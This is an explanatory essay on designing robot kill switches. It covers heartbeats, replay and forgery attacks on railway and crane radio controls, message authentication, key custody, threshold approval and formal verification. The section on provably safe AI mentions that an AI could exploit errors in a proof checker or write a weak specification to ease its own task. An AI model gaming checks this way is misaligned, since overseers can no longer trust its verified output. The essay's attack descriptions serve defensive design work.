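Bu and colleagues solved the problem with a watchdog, a timer that shuts something down unless a signal keeps restarting it. The watchdog ran on the motor controller's board and turned off the motors after one second without a message. The system therefore had to keep sending commands even when a robot was supposed to stand still. One second is twice the limit that IEC 62745 recommends, but it was probably a sensible choice for robots controlled over Wi-Fi in a busy plaza.

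The same fault could occur inside a kill switch if its microcontroller froze with the output to the contactor still on. One remedy is a circuit that passes current to the contactor's coil only while the microcontroller keeps switching its output on and off. If the program freezes, the output stays in one state and the contactor opens.

The transmitter needs similar care, because a frozen program there might keep sending heartbeats after the operator presses the button. The standard requires a transmitter to stop transmitting if it detects a fault that could disable a safety function. It also requires a ready way to silence the transmitter, such as a battery that the operator can pull out without a tool. Wiring the button to cut the radio's power also stops transmission, without relying on the program.

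### False stop signals on the railways

Railways have long used remote stop commands, and a recent case in Poland shows what happens when the receiver doesn't check who sent them. In August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped trains across the country. Cheap radio equipment was enough to trigger the railway's radio-stop system, which halts trains that receive a particular signal. The command had neither encryption nor authentication, according to a Wired article quoted in Super Punch's *The “cyberattack” on Poland's railway* (2023).

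False emergency signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in Poland over one weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The following Tuesday, they halted another 25 in four regions, Reuters reported in *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023). The network's operator told TVN24 that the passengers had been in no danger (*Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*).

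Accounts of the motive differ. Wired described the disruption as sabotage, apparently in support of Russia, because the Russian anthem and parts of a speech by Vladimir Putin accompanied the signals. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cites a cybersecurity website that considered a prank more likely. The police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving officer. A system with no authentication doesn't record who sent a command, so its operator can't tell from the messages alone who sent them or why.

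In *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, Yaniv Mallet of the rail security company Cylus told Industrial Cyber that the designers of many older rail systems concentrated on fail-safe mechanisms and didn't regard a stopped train as a concern. They hadn't planned for someone deliberately stopping many trains. The designer of a robot fleet could easily make the same mistake. A stopped train is stable, but a hundred humanoids that lose power together might fall on people nearby.

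The second case concerns US freight trains. A device on the last wagon reports on the rear of the train to the locomotive and, as SecurityWeek explains, can also receive commands to apply the brakes there. In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about the radio link between the two in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*. Only a checksum protects the messages, so anyone who knows the format can produce valid ones, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-1727.

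CISA warned that false commands could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The risk of brake failure makes this flaw more serious than the Polish one and supports the requirement that a kill switch be able only to cut the power. An attacker would have to be within radio range, and CISA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

The weakness is slow to fix because it lies in a protocol that several manufacturers' devices share. Siemens said it planned no software fix for its devices. The US railway association is working on new equipment and protocols. According to Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*, a researcher first reported the problem in 2012, and the association intends to introduce the replacement by 2027. If robot makers agree on a common format for stop messages, that format will be just as hard to change later.

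### Industrial remote controls

The remote controls for cranes and mining machines are closer to a robot's kill switch, because they have emergency stop buttons and must meet machine safety standards. For *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (2019), Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues examined the documentation of 17 manufacturers and tested products from seven. All seven products accepted replayed commands, which are genuine messages that somebody has recorded and sent again. The researchers also moved full-sized cranes at several sites, with the sites' consent.

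Most of these products had a pairing code, a number that identifies which transmitter the receiver should respond to. It prevents two cranes on the same site from responding to each other's controls. But the code is the same in every message, so it doesn't protect against somebody who has recorded a message. Garage door remotes were generally better protected because they changed part of the message every time.

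The transmitters sent the emergency stop in the same way as any other command, with no special protection, so an attacker could keep a machine out of action by repeating it. In every case, Andersson and colleagues could also switch a machine back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. A false restart is more dangerous than a false stop, which wastes working time, because it can kill a mechanic who relied on the stop. A kill switch would be safer if it had no radio command for restarting and somebody had to reset it at the robot.

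One product sent heartbeats to show that the operator was within range, and the researchers also forged those. A heartbeat without authentication is therefore fail-safe against faults but not against an attacker. Another product included a changing code in its messages, but its receiver didn't check the code. Ordinary use doesn't reveal this error because genuine messages work either way, so a test has to include false messages to find it.

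Trend Micro (2019), the security company that employed the researchers, said the problem was worse because such devices stay in use for a long time and are hard to update. One factory had fitted a radio control to its crane in 2012 and not changed it since. To update a receiver, a technician normally has to climb to the top of the machine, open the enclosure and connect a cable.

### Authentication, replay and the storage of keys

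The usual protection is a message authentication code, a short tag that the transmitter calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key, repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the tags differ. A random guess at an eight-byte tag has a 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ chance of being right. Encryption alone is not enough, because it hides a message's contents without proving who sent it.

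A tag doesn't stop an attacker from replaying a recorded message, because the recorded tag is still valid. The transmitter therefore includes a number that increases with every message, and the receiver rejects any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. At ten heartbeats a second, a four-byte counter runs out after 13.6 years, which is within the life of some industrial machines. An eight-byte counter will never run out in practice. A one-byte command with the eight-byte counter and the tag takes 17 bytes, compared with the Army switch's single unauthenticated byte.

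The receiver has to store the last number even when its battery is flat, or old messages would become valid again after a battery change. The counter gives the order of messages but not their age. If a network delivers a second's worth of heartbeats late, every number is still new, so the robot keeps running on outdated permission. Bu and colleagues advise planning for signal delays and suggest that some robots should discard old commands they have not yet processed.

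The receiver can check the age of messages by sending out a random number every so often and accepting only heartbeats whose tag includes a recent one. This requires a two-way radio link. The transmitter and receiver could instead use clocks, but an ordinary quartz clock can drift by nearly two seconds a day, so it would need correcting several times a day to enforce a half-second age limit.

Authentication adds a new way to fail, because a receiver with the wrong key or a damaged counter would reject even a genuine stop command. With a heartbeat, this failure is safe, because the receiver also rejects the heartbeats and opens the contactor within half a second. In a switch that only waits for a stop command, the same fault leaves the robot running and goes unnoticed until the next test.

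The keys need protection too. If every robot has a different key, someone who takes one robot apart learns nothing about the others' keys. Security chips can store a key and calculate tags without revealing it. But a shared key must also be stored in the receiver, which is on the robot. A robot that opened its own switch and read the key could produce its own heartbeats, so tamper detection should erase the key as well as cut the power.

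Digital signatures avoid this weakness because the receiver needs only a public key, which can check heartbeats but can't produce them. However, the signatures are large. *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*, UA.News' summary of advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), lists ML-DSA-87 as the approved signature method. Each ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, so sending ten a second would need about 370 kilobits per second, which is easy for Wi-Fi but too much for a slow long-range radio.

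A heartbeat carries only one piece of information, which allows a method that needs less computation. It uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The transmitter starts with a secret random number and applies the function 864,000 times, once for every heartbeat in a day, and the receiver stores the final result. The transmitter then sends the intermediate values in reverse order, and the receiver applies the function to each one and checks that the result matches the last value it accepted. If heartbeats have gone missing, the receiver applies the function a few more times to reach that value.

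Somebody who has heard every value so far can't calculate the next one, and the receiver contains no secret to steal. The method still needs a check on the age of messages. The operator also has to give the receiver a new final value every day, perhaps by plugging the transmitter into the switch each morning. That would add a connector to a device that should have as few as possible.

### What IEC 62745 requires

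IEC 62745 covers accidental faults thoroughly. Every wireless control must have an automatic stop that acts when the signal is lost, and at least one safety stop that a person triggers. These functions must reach at least PL c or SIL 1, and no single fault may disable any of them. On a channel that corrupts one bit in a thousand, the chance of accepting a corrupted message must be below 1 in 100 million, unless the messages differ from each other in enough bits to meet an alternative rule.

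The 2017 edition gives much less protection against a deliberate attack. Each message must contain an address so that it affects only the intended machine, but this arrangement only has to resist accidental change. A fixed pairing code like the one Andersson and colleagues recorded and replayed could meet that requirement. For installations that must prevent unauthorised use, the standard gives the examples of a key-operated switch and an access code on the transmitter, but neither stops someone who brings a different transmitter.

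A second edition is in preparation. National committees voted on a draft until February 2026, and the European listing gives June 2027 as the publication date. The draft makes protection against unauthorised use compulsory and adds a clause on cybersecurity, with graded levels of protection against jamming and against recording and replay. If the final text keeps these levels, a buyer could specify one in a contract instead of relying on the maker's general assurance that the radio is secure.

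The draft also tightens a rule that affects the Army's design, in which one faulty numbering switch could give a unit another drone's number. The current standard says such switches may need extra checks, and the draft requires them. A note in the draft adds that a wireless emergency stop should not be the machine's only one, so a robot should also have a wired button on its body for people close enough to reach it.

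### Cryptography that has to last as long as the robot

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company had found mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography that secures the internet, through tests of unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of cryptographic algorithms that should also withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

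A company can replace the cryptography on its servers within months, but a robot may stay in service for 15 years. The NSA had addressed such long-lived equipment three days earlier. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes its warning that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys on which a device bases all its other checks) may be hard to update during the device's life. A buyer who doesn't insist on quantum-resistant cryptography when buying may have to replace the hardware later. NSA slides give a lead time of a decade for many such systems.

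A factory decides which keys a device will trust, and if somebody later learns to forge signatures for those keys, no update can fix the problem. Ounsworth (2025) suggested the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for this danger in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a discussion on a cryptography forum.

An attacker who could forge stop commands could cause a mass shutdown. Forged heartbeats would be worse, because a hijacker could keep a robot running even after its operator pressed the kill switch. In both cases, a wired button that opens the contactor directly would still work for people within reach.

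Only a small group knows which algorithms are affected, so a designer can't just avoid them. The safest choice is to use only methods on the NSA's current list. According to UA.News, the list keeps AES-256 for encryption with shared keys, and SHA-384 and SHA-512 for hashing. Tags built from these methods are short enough for a heartbeat, and the hash chain needs no other methods. Researchers are also using AI to test these methods. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack on a reduced version of AES, which did not affect any system in use.

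The NSA also wants new equipment to have enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. This conflicts with the earlier case for a switch that never accepts updates. An update connection would let the owner replace a broken algorithm, but an intruder could also use it to replace a secure one.

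A good compromise is to put the message checking in a small sealed module that a technician can swap by hand. The module would contain the radio, the keys and a program that nobody can alter, and the contactor would open whenever the module was missing. Replacing 1,000 modules is expensive, but cheaper than replacing 1,000 robots. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA wants agencies to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. A robot waiting for a new module could similarly work behind a barrier with a wired stop button.

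### Who should hold the keys?

Good cryptography ensures that only people with the key can operate the switch, but somebody still has to decide who gets the key. The philosopher Patrick Lin, in Stanford CIS's *Killing the immortal*, called kill switches for robots a "no-brainer" but thought it unclear whether governments or owners would control them.

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, considered the same question for weapons in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (Scientific American, 2014). The insurgent group ISIS had captured the city of Mosul along with enough American equipment for three Iraqi army divisions, including tanks and helicopters. The United States then began air strikes against weapons it had supplied. Zittrain pointed out that owners could already disable a stolen iPhone, and asked why a tank should lack the same protection.

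Zittrain's simplest mechanism is an expiry date. A weapon would work past that date only if it received a coded renewal from a satellite, which would be sent routinely unless somebody had stolen the weapon. This is a heartbeat with a very long interval, and it fails safe in the same way, since the weapon still expires if thieves shield its antenna. The long interval means the mechanism tolerates dead zones but is useless in an emergency, because a robot with a monthly renewal could run for up to a month after a hijack.

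Zittrain suggested three possible holders of the key. The first was the weapons' owner, so the Iraqi government could have disabled the weapons that ISIS paraded after capturing Mosul. The second was the supplying government, but this would turn weapons into a service, and Zittrain expected many buyers to go elsewhere. The third was the United Nations Security Council, which would have to vote to use the switch.

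Scientific American also printed Zittrain's own reservations. Zittrain worried that the switch might fail when needed, and worried more that an enemy might hack it to disable the rightful owners' weapons. Governments that trusted the switches might also supply more weapons, which would leave the world worse off if the switches proved easy to remove.

For civilian robots, the owner is the obvious first choice to send the stop command, because the owner's staff are nearby and know what the robot is doing. But an owner who is using the robot to hurt somebody won't send it, and an owner can't respond to a flaw in thousands of robots that belong to other people.

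The maker would probably hear of such a flaw first, and can react to it. However, a maker that holds the keys to 50,000 robots is an attractive target for thieves. It could also threaten to stop a customer's robots in a dispute over payment or repairs. Makers sometimes go bankrupt, and it is unclear who would then send the heartbeats.

A government has a better claim to act for the public than a company does, but it also has more opportunity for coercion. Even if the law lets a government order a shutdown, the owner has a chance to object or go to court, and a government that holds the key can stop the robots without giving the owner that chance. The problem is worse across borders, because a country whose hospitals and warehouses depended on foreign robots would have to consider, in any serious dispute, that another government could switch the robots off.

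The harm a stolen key can do depends on what it controls. Someone who steals one robot's transmitter can stop that robot or keep it running, but the owner will soon notice that the transmitter is missing. When someone copies a key that controls a whole fleet, nothing goes missing to alert the owner. It is sensible to keep each robot's key only in its own transmitter and switch, with no central list, so that a burglar in the maker's offices finds no keys to copy.

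If one server sends heartbeats to every robot a company has sold, a failure of that server stops all the robots, whether an attacker or an engineer's mistake caused it. With a separate transmitter at each site, a transmitter failure stops only the robots at that site.

### Threshold approval

A dangerous power can also be shared among several parties. With threshold approval, the switch acts only if a minimum number of key holders agree, such as any three of five. The holders might be the owner, the maker, a regulator, an insurer and an independent safety body.

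The cryptographer Adi Shamir's secret sharing divides a key in this way. In the simplest version, which needs two holders, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one point on the line. Together, the two points determine the line and therefore the key. A line through just one of them could cross the axis at any height, so a single holder learns nothing about the key. A version that needs three holders uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

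When the holders combine their points, however, the whole key briefly exists in one place, where somebody could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder produces part of a signature without revealing their share of the key, and the parts combine into one signature that the switch checks like any other. The switch needs no extra logic, which keeps any proof of its design short.

Suppose that each holder has a 90% chance of responding within five minutes, and that a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any particular key in a year. If these events are independent, the choice of threshold has the following effects:

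| Keys needed | Chance that enough holders respond in five minutes | Chance that a thief obtains enough keys in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |

Three of five is better than a single key on both measures. As with the heartbeats, though, the result depends on the keyholders being independent of one another. If all five keep their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw exposes every key. If they live in the same country, one government can pressure all of them, and a power cut at night may make most of them unreachable.

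Threshold approval, which requires a minimum number of people to approve a stop command, is too slow to stop a robot that is chasing somebody. If approval takes five minutes, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 450 m in that time. Any person with the right transmitter should be able to stop a single robot at once. A site's operator should probably be able to stop every robot there, since a false alarm would affect only that site. A threshold makes sense for a command that would stop robots belonging to many owners.

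Even there, the delay could be harmful. Sabouri described an attack that could spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth, and it might reach many more of them in five minutes. The holders could reduce the delay by keeping someone on call and practising, as hospitals do for emergencies. But if they agree in advance to approve every request within seconds, they no longer provide much of a check.

It also matters whether the holders approve stopping or approve running. In Zittrain's proposal, the Security Council would vote to disable weapons, so a single veto would keep them working. If the Council instead had to vote to renew permission for them to run, a single veto would disable them. If *k* of *n* holders must approve each renewal, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can cause a shutdown by doing nothing. That means three holders when three of five must approve, but only one when all five must,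 so an illness or a lost password could be enough.

Restarting deserves a stricter rule than stopping, because a mistaken restart is more dangerous than a mistaken stop. IEC 62745 has such a rule for machines with several transmitters. Any transmitter with an emergency stop can stop the machine, but the machine can't move again until someone has reset every transmitter used to stop it. A mechanic who presses the button before reaching into a robot therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone else to leave the robot off.

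## What can a formal proof guarantee about the switch?

A kill switch with an authenticated heartbeat has to check every message, time the gaps between them and keep the contactor open until somebody resets it. Some mistakes in this logic appear only when two events coincide, such as a reset and a stop command arriving within the same hundredth of a second, and testers could easily miss them. Formal verification covers all such coincidences because it proves that the design meets its specification in every case.

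### A switch with two states

For the proof, the switch becomes a state machine, a device that is always in one of a few states and changes between them by fixed rules. This one has two. In RUN, it commands the relay that feeds the contactor's coil to close, and in STOPPED, it commands the relay to open. It starts up in STOPPED. Every 10 milliseconds it takes a step, in which it reads four inputs:

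- **Heartbeat:** a valid message has arrived. This restarts the timer but doesn't change the state.
- **Stop command:** the operator has pressed the button.
- **Timer expiry:** too much time has passed since the last heartbeat. This input stays on until another heartbeat arrives.
- **Manual reset:** somebody has pressed the reset button on the robot.

The switch then applies the first of these rules that fits:

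1. If there is a stop command or the timer has expired, the next state is STOPPED.
2. Otherwise, if there is a reset, the next state is RUN.
3. Otherwise, the state stays the same.

The safety property is that after a stop command or a timeout, the switch commands the relay open from the next step until somebody resets it. Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

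G((stop ∨ timeout) → X(reset R open))

G means "at every step", ∨ means "or", → means "implies" and X means "at the next step". "reset R open" means the command stays open up to and including the step in which a reset arrives, or forever if none arrives.

### The proof by induction

The claim is that if a stop command or timeout occurs at step *n*, the switch is in STOPPED from step *n* + 1 through the step at which the first reset after step *n* arrives. If no reset arrives, it stays in STOPPED indefinitely.

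1. **The next step (*k* = 1).** Rule 1 applies at step *n*, whatever state the switch is in and whatever else arrives. The switch is therefore in STOPPED at step *n* + 1.
2. **Every later step.** Assume that the claim is true for some *k*, and that no reset arrives at step *n* + *k* either. Rule 2 then can't apply. Rule 1 would put the switch in STOPPED, and rule 3 would leave it there, so it is also in STOPPED at step *n* + *k* + 1.

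Part 1 proves the claim for *k* = 1, and part 2 extends it to 2, 3 and so on. In STOPPED, the switch always commands the relay open, so the safety property holds.

Rule 1 must come before rule 2. Otherwise, a reset at the same moment as a stop command would put the switch in RUN, and part 1 of the proof would fail.

The timer needs its own short proof. It counts the steps since the last heartbeat, and a designer who wants it to act after half a second might set the limit at 50 steps of 10 milliseconds. But restarting the count takes one step and changing the state takes another, so the relay command would change after 520 milliseconds. The correct limit is 48 steps. Anyone who tried to prove that the command changes within half a second would find this error at once, but a tester with a stopwatch would probably never notice it.

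A computer can check all this by trying every case, because each part of the induction concerns only a single step. Two states, 49 timer values and eight combinations of the other three inputs make 784 cases. Testing every possible history would be infeasible, because the switch takes 360,000 steps in an hour and the number of different input sequences in that hour has about 325,000 digits.

The settling delay for a humanoid would add a third state and a second timer. A 4-second delay would raise the number of cases to about 470,000, which a computer can still check in moments. The specification would also have to state that a second press doesn't restart the delay.

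### Mistakes in the specification

A switch can be unsafe even if its proof is valid. Suppose the reset button jams in the pressed position. A stop command opens the relay for one step, the jammed button closes it again, and the robot keeps its power until the timer expires for lack of heartbeats from the transmitter. When the heartbeats return, the robot starts by itself. None of this violates the safety property, because the relay stayed open until a reset. The designer has to change the specification so that a reset counts only if somebody has released the button and pressed it again since the stop.

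A switch that never closed its relay would also satisfy the property, but the robot would never move. The specification therefore needs a second property, that the relay closes after a proper reset as long as heartbeats keep arriving and nobody has sent a stop command.

A proof tool cannot detect a requirement that is missing from the specification. The best protection is a specification short enough for an engineer, an operator and an accident investigator to read and debate. The switch's specification fits on a page, and keeping it that short is a good reason not to add features.

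### What else has to be true

The induction concerns commands in a model. For a real robot to lose its power, several other things have to be true:

- The compiler, which translates the source code into the processor's instructions, does so correctly.
- The processor carries out those instructions as its manual describes, and its memory keeps what the program stores there.
- The clock keeps time. At half speed, the half-second limit becomes a full second.
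- Only the operator's transmitter can produce valid heartbeats, which depends on the cryptography and on who holds the keys.
- The contact opens when the coil loses its current, which a welded contact will not do.

If the clock stops, the switch takes no more steps, so a closed relay stays closed. This doesn't violate the safety property, which only concerns a next step that never comes. The circuit that feeds the coil only while the microcontroller keeps switching its output on and off solves this problem in hardware.

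Good verification projects publish such assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume* lists them for seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system) that keeps other programs apart. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The seL4 project argues that the list lets people concentrate on checking a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines.

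More work can remove some assumptions. On several processors, the seL4 proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the source code. A kill switch might have only a few hundred instructions, so the same step should be much easier. But some assumption about the physical world always remains. The seL4 project gives the example of a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory.

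### A circuit without a program

The three rules of the state machine also fit into one line of logic:

next RUN = (no stop) and (no timeout) and (reset or RUN)

An electrician can build this from a relay with a spare contact. The coil's current passes through a stop contact and a timeout contact in series, and then through either the reset button or the relay's spare contact. While the relay is closed, the spare contact keeps the coil supplied. If the stop or timeout contact opens, the relay and its spare contact open too, and only the reset button can close the relay again.

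The logical proof for this circuit is a table with 16 rows. It needs no assumptions about a compiler, a processor or start-up code, because the circuit uses none of them. The parts can still fail, but only in a few ways. A contact can weld or fail to close, and a wire can break or touch another. An engineer can work through these faults, one at a time, on a sheet of paper. By contrast, a microcontroller with just 2 kilobytes of memory has 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible memory states.

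The timeout can also work without software. Each heartbeat recharges a capacitor, which drains through a resistor, and the timeout contact opens when the capacitor's voltage gets too low. This timer is less exact than a software one. If the resistor and capacitor can each be off by 10%, a nominal half-second timeout may last anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, so the designer should aim for a shorter time.

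However, a few relays and capacitors can't check a message authentication code. A sensible compromise is to let a microcontroller check the messages and send the relay circuit one pulse for each valid heartbeat. The proof then mainly has to show that the program sends a pulse only after a message with the correct tag and a higher number than the last. This is still the hardest part of the proof, but the timing and latching no longer depend on software.

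### How verified software has held up

The developers of seL4 completed the proof of its main functions in 2009. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, small defects were found in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about the compiler and hardware. This contrast is more convincing than the clean record alone because the verified and unverified code have been used together in the same kernel. Heiser (2026), a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, describes seL4 as "bug-free in a strong sense", subject to assumptions.

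DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against people trying to break it. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a programme that rebuilt the software of a hobbyist quadcopter and of Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. At the start, professional hackers easily took over both aircraft. The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code.

Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the hackers had the source code and documentation for the rebuilt aircraft and attended design meetings. They attacked the aircraft at the end of each of three 18-month phases and failed to disrupt them every time, even when they could run their own programs, with full privileges, in the part of the computer that handled the helicopter's camera. DARPA was confident enough to repeat this test in flight with two pilots on board. Air & Space Forces Magazine's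 *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reported that DARPA later invited everyone at the DEF CON hacker convention to take over the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded.

In these tests, seL4 stopped an intruder in one partition of a computer from reaching the programs in another, so a manufacturer could propose running the kill switch in a partition of the robot's main computer. But the switch would then depend on the whole kernel and on every device that can write directly to memory, and it would share the main computer's clock and power supply.

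The HACMS researchers also proved that the aircraft would act on every authenticated message they received. A kill switch needs the same guarantee for its stop command. Rule 1 provides it once the command reaches the state machine, but neither proof guarantees that a message will arrive.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) identifies an attack that HACMS didn't consider, in which an attacker sends commands that look harmless but make the aircraft fail. A drone needs many commands to fly, and some combinations of them may be dangerous. A switch that only cuts the power needs few commands, so an attacker has few to exploit in this way.

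### Errors at the edges of a proof

Compilers deserve particular suspicion. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random programs in the language C. They translated each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed for a program with only one correct result, at least one compiler was wrong.

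"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 compiler errors found over three years. Every compiler tested sometimes produced incorrect code without warning, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical equipment. A compiler supplied with Ubuntu Linux, for example, produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255. A kill switch compares its timer with a limit in the same way, so a similar error could keep the timer from ever expiring.

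CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, did much better. Yang and colleagues found errors that made it produce incorrect code, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover. According to a passage that seL4 quotes from their study, by early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no such errors, after about six years of processor time.

The same pattern appears in larger systems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified programs that keep copies of data consistent on several servers. They found 16 errors:

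| Where the error was | Number of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It didn't rule out carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols. The three systems were research prototypes, so the number of errors may not be typical of finished products. The location of the errors is more informative. Most came from a few hundred lines of connecting code, whose writers had wrongly assumed, for example, that the network never loses or repeats a message.

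A kill switch has the same kind of connecting code between its radio and its state machine. Fixing the message length at 17 bytes keeps this code simple, since the program can reject a message of any other length without interpreting it. Testers should still send the receiver messages that are split, repeated, cut short or too long. They should also test the verification tool with a deliberately wrong design, such as one with rules 1 and 2 swapped. If the tool accepts that design, nobody should trust its result for the real one.

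Parts that each work as proved can still be dangerous in combination, as Anjana Rajan of Atalanta argues in a keynote abstract published by seL4 (2026). A switch may be proved to cut the power within half a second, and a humanoid's controller may be proved to keep the robot balanced while it has power, but when the switch cuts the power, the 70 kg robot can still fall on somebody.

### The case for provably safe AI, and the objections

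Some researchers hope to use proofs to control AI itself. Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose that powerful hardware run only programs that come with a proof of safety.

Their plan relies on the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. One checker they cite has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, and the AI must not write either of those.

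Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only safe path. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. The argument works well for the two-state switch, because a computer can check all 784 cases and find either a proof or a counterexample. It is less convincing for a whole machine, because the theorem applies to the formal description and an attacker can use something the description omits.

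They also suggest a kill switch for AI systems in which a computing chip would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens that soon expire. Whoever issues the tokens could shut the systems down by stopping the supply. This is an authenticated heartbeat for chips, and it has the same weakness, because an attacker who can alter the chip that checks the tokens could defeat it.

Critics object mainly to drawing conclusions about the physical world from formal descriptions. Their five arguments differ greatly in how much they matter for a kill switch.

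One limit is that proofs are about symbols, not physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification couldn't rule out a short circuit or a defective transistor. The same limit applies to the switch, since a proof can't stop its contacts from welding shut. But the physical part of the switch is small and people have measured how often contactors fail, so engineers can estimate the remaining risk.

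Another problem is that the worst dangers are too complex to describe. To prove that a machine can't make harmful DNA, somebody would have to define harm and predict how any sequence would affect a human body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls such predictions far beyond current science. The switch largely avoids this problem because its specification concerns the state of one relay. A person decides when to press the button, so the specification doesn't need to define harm.

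The switch begins every run in a known state, with its timer at a known value. Critics also object that nobody can measure the world precisely enough to start such a prediction, but this barely applies to the switch's logic. It does apply to a proof that the robot will come to rest without hurting anyone, because a human body has trillions of cells.

The critics also doubt that AI will make the necessary modelling feasible before dangerous AI arrives. The switch doesn't depend on that progress, because an engineer can write its proof without AI.

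Their last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Somebody could have loaded a different program, or fitted an altered chip that passes every ordinary test. This problem is as serious for the switch as for any other device. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this part of their plan is unfinished, and their list of open problems includes a mathematical framework for proving things about hardware and a formal theory of tamper detection.

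A bet may soon give some evidence of how far proofs can extend to hardware. In the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a sceptic bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. The sceptic wins if nobody has designed such a lock and made at least three by the end of 2026, or if somebody then picks it. These odds make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning.

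A lock is harder to prove secure than a kill switch. Its security depends on the exact shape and play of its metal parts, and an unexpected tool may defeat it. Most of a kill switch can be built from digital logic, which existing methods can verify. If the sceptic wins, that would be a reason for caution about proofs that an enclosure is tamper-proof, but it would not weaken the proof of the state machine.

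### What AI-written proofs make cheaper

The proof of seL4 took decades of combined work, and this kind of effort is a major reason verified software is still rare. AI is now quickly reducing the work required. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported on "vericoding", in which a model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the narrower task of automatic verification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

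These figures are a year old, and models have become much more capable since. In 2026, researchers combined a language model with older proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4's verification.

An 82% success rate is acceptable for writing proofs because when a proof is wrong, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Failures take computing time but don't weaken the switch. An AI could, however, exploit an error in the checker, deliberately or by chance. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written checker helps guard against this and takes little effort.

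AI saves little work on the two-state machine because the proof is already short. It helps more with the code that checks the authentication tags, and with proving that the compiled instructions match the source code. If a manufacturer replaces the radio or the microcontroller, much of the old proof may no longer apply, and an AI model could repair it in hours instead of weeks.

Somebody still has to decide what the switch should do when the reset button jams, measure how fast the contactor opens and check that the right program is on the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them find omissions. That is wise, because a model that writes both the program and the specification can make its own task easier by writing a weak specification, which an engineer in a hurry might not notice.

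The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. Likewise, a verified switch can stop a misbehaving robot but doesn't make the robot less likely to misbehave.

### Failure rates and what they count

The safety integrity ratings, PL and SIL, are based largely on the average rate of dangerous failures, which a proof can't provide. Dangerous failures are those that leave the safety function unable to act, so a failure that stops the robot unnecessarily doesn't count.

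| Performance level | Nearest SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
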